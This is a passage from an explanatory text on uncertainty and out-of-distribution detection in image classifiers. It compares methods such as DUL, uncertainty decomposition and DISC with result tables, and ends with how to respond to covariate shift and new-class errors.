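| CIFAR-10 | Even probabilities on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Even probabilities on outliers | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.3% | 56.3% | 12.5% |
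| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Even probabilities on outliers | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy pictures fell by nearly 15 points, but accuracy on familiar pictures barely fell, so a developer who checked only familiar pictures would have missed the drop. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy on noisy pictures hardly changed, but detection improved only slightly.

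Accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have dropped so much partly because the outliers came from a shrunken version of ImageNet. ImageNet contains CIFAR-10's classes, so unless the researchers removed those pictures, they were training the network to be unsure about some animals and vehicles it was supposed to recognise. With outliers from TIN-597 instead, accuracy on noisy pictures fell less, to 80.5%.

The weight on the outlier loss also matters, as Zhang and colleagues found when they varied it for two training methods in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment. With the even-probabilities method, the smallest weight cut the share of outliers accepted from 35% to 8% but raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger cut the share only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%. With a method based on the energy score, the smallest weight cut the share from 21% to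 15% without increasing the error rate. The error rates differ from those in the main comparison, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so only the trend is informative. A small weight can therefore often give much of the benefit, as long as the developer measures accuracy on shifted pictures when choosing it.

**Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL)**, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, represents uncertainty in two ways: through the average class probabilities and through the spread around them. The network outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. For apes and bears, it can output the parameters (80, 20) or (4, 1). Both give ape an average probability of 80%, but the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points for (80, 20) and 16 for (4, 1). DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier so that this spread grows on outliers while the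 average class probabilities stay close to what they were. It uses the spread as the score for new classes.

In the table, DUL matched ordinary training's accuracy on noisy pictures and detected outliers at least as well as the even-probabilities method. Its small gains in accuracy are less certain, because the CIFAR-100 result on noisy pictures varied by about 3 points between runs. DUL also needs outlier examples, and on the ImageNet classes it still accepted almost half of the outliers. Noise is only one kind of covariate shift, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with slides from elsewhere.

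Training a separate rejector on a frozen classifier's features, as POSCOD does, avoids this loss of accuracy. But the rejector can still withhold correct answers about shifted images, so coverage may fall instead.

### Whether uncertainty reveals its cause

A long-standing idea in uncertainty estimation is to identify the source of a likely error by separating two kinds of uncertainty. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from the data, as when leaves hide most of an animal, and remains however much the network learns. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from what the network has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. In principle, aleatoric uncertainty should indicate an ambiguous picture of a known class, and epistemic uncertainty a covariate shift or a new class.

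Researchers commonly estimate the two by running several versions of a network, such as an ensemble or repeated runs with dropout. Entropy, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, then splits into two parts:

entropy of the averaged probabilities = average entropy of the runs + disagreement between runs

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement, known as mutual information, for epistemic uncertainty. With two runs and two classes, the split looks like this:

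| Probability of ape in each run | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The top row fits fur behind leaves, and the middle row fits an animal that the runs classify differently. But a meerkat can also produce the bottom row, where both measures are low, if every version of the network relies on the same ape-like feature.

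Jaeger and colleagues included both measures among the dropout scores in FD-Shifts, so the prediction could be tested. Average entropy should have done best on familiar pictures and disagreement on shifted and new-class ones, but the results did not follow this pattern. The distinction may still be sound in theory, because the test covered only the usual estimates of it. Developers cannot reliably use those estimates to determine why a picture is risky.

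This failure matters little for the decision to reject. Xia and Bouganis point out that if a system should reject both misclassified pictures of known classes and pictures of new classes, it does not need to tell them apart.

Jaziri and colleagues argue that no single score can identify the kind of shift. In their proof, they take a group of pictures that all have the same score, such as 0.4, and change how common each picture is within the group. This changes the distribution of pictures but not the distribution of scores. It can be done in many ways, so two different shifts can produce identical score distributions. The proof doesn't show that fog and meerkats are such a pair, but CIFAR-10 networks also gave heavily overlapping scores to real outlier sets.

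Their alternative, DISC, describes each picture with many numbers. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, trained only on familiar ones:

1. Add a set amount of noise to the picture and let the model remove it.
2. Compare the noisy picture with the cleaned one using several measures, including pixel differences, structure, texture and fine detail.
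3. Repeat this at different noise levels.
4. Put all the results in one list and use it to sort pictures by kind of shift, either by clustering or with a small network trained on labelled examples.

A flipped photograph and a blackened patch may cause similar errors at one noise level but differ in structure or texture at another. Jaziri and colleagues compared DISC with a list of ten ordinary outlier scores, and used five outlier sets for each collection of known classes:

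| Known classes | Sorting method | Ordinary scores together | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet | Clustering | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 33.7% | 62.0% |

The gain on ImageNet is large, but the results on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal. The trained network reached only 43% on CIFAR-10 with the energy score alone, so much of the benefit there came from using more than one number.

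But the groups in this test are individual datasets, not sources of error. For ImageNet they were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, corrupted ImageNet pictures and two sets of difficult photographs, one of known classes and one of new ones. A method can recognise the digits by their style without determining whether they belong to a known class. The trained version also needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it has no label for an unexpected kind. DISC cannot identify an inlier error because it does not use the classifier's answer. It also takes much more computation than an ordinary score, because the diffusion model must clean every picture at several noise levels.

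EGUR-A makes a more modest distinction that is closer to the practical question. It divides rejected pictures into those that resemble the known classes but lack evidence for the proposed one, and those that resemble no known class. A classifier of dogs and cats might put a fox in the first group, so a picture in that group may still belong to a new class.

If the estimates are good, the combined rule can also be used to identify the likely source of an error. For the odd-looking animal at the start of this section, new classes account for 0.30 of the 0.335 error probability, so an error would have a 90% chance of being due to a new class. For the blurred ape, that chance is 0.02 ÷ 0.167, or 12%.

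### Responding to each source

When a person can check a rejected picture, the immediate response to all three sources is to refer it to that person. Identifying the source matters for what happens next.

| Likely source | What may help with this picture | What may prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier error | A person's judgement, or another photograph if the evidence is missing | A stronger classifier or more examples of rare variants |
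| Covariate shift | Correcting the camera or the image, or referral | Labelled pictures from the new setting, adaptation and a new threshold |
| New-class shift | Identification by someone who knows classes outside the list | Enough examples to add the class, or a rejector trained to exclude it |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows how similar failures can call for different repairs. A car built for European roads might misread a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the conditions its developers planned for. It might also misread a rare European sign because the training data contained too few examples, or a well-represented one because the model didn't learn to recognize it in training. More European data could fix the error on the rare sign but not the error on the Chinese sign. To fix the error on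 the well-represented sign, the developers would need to change the training.

Covariate shift may not require any change to the classifier. Its causes, according to Hodge and colleagues, include blurred cameras, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. If a dirty lens is blurring the pictures, cleaning it is better than retraining the classifier on them. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment how the system should respond to an alert, how to judge the alert's seriousness and how to correct the cause.

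A wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that makes the classifier worse. If a system treats meerkats as a covariate shift and adapts its features to them, it may move their features closer to those of the apes. If a developer treats foggy apes as a new class, the classifier will learn to separate two groups that should have the same label. Automatic diagnosis is therefore safest when it only sorts pictures for review and a person confirms the class before anyone changes the model.

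Reviewing only rejected pictures would also distort the developer's count. In the earlier batch of 10,000, the system accepted 8,700 pictures, including 200 of the 500 new-class pictures. A random check of 1,000 accepted pictures would find about 23 of those 200, among them some of the confident errors that are most useful for training a rejector.
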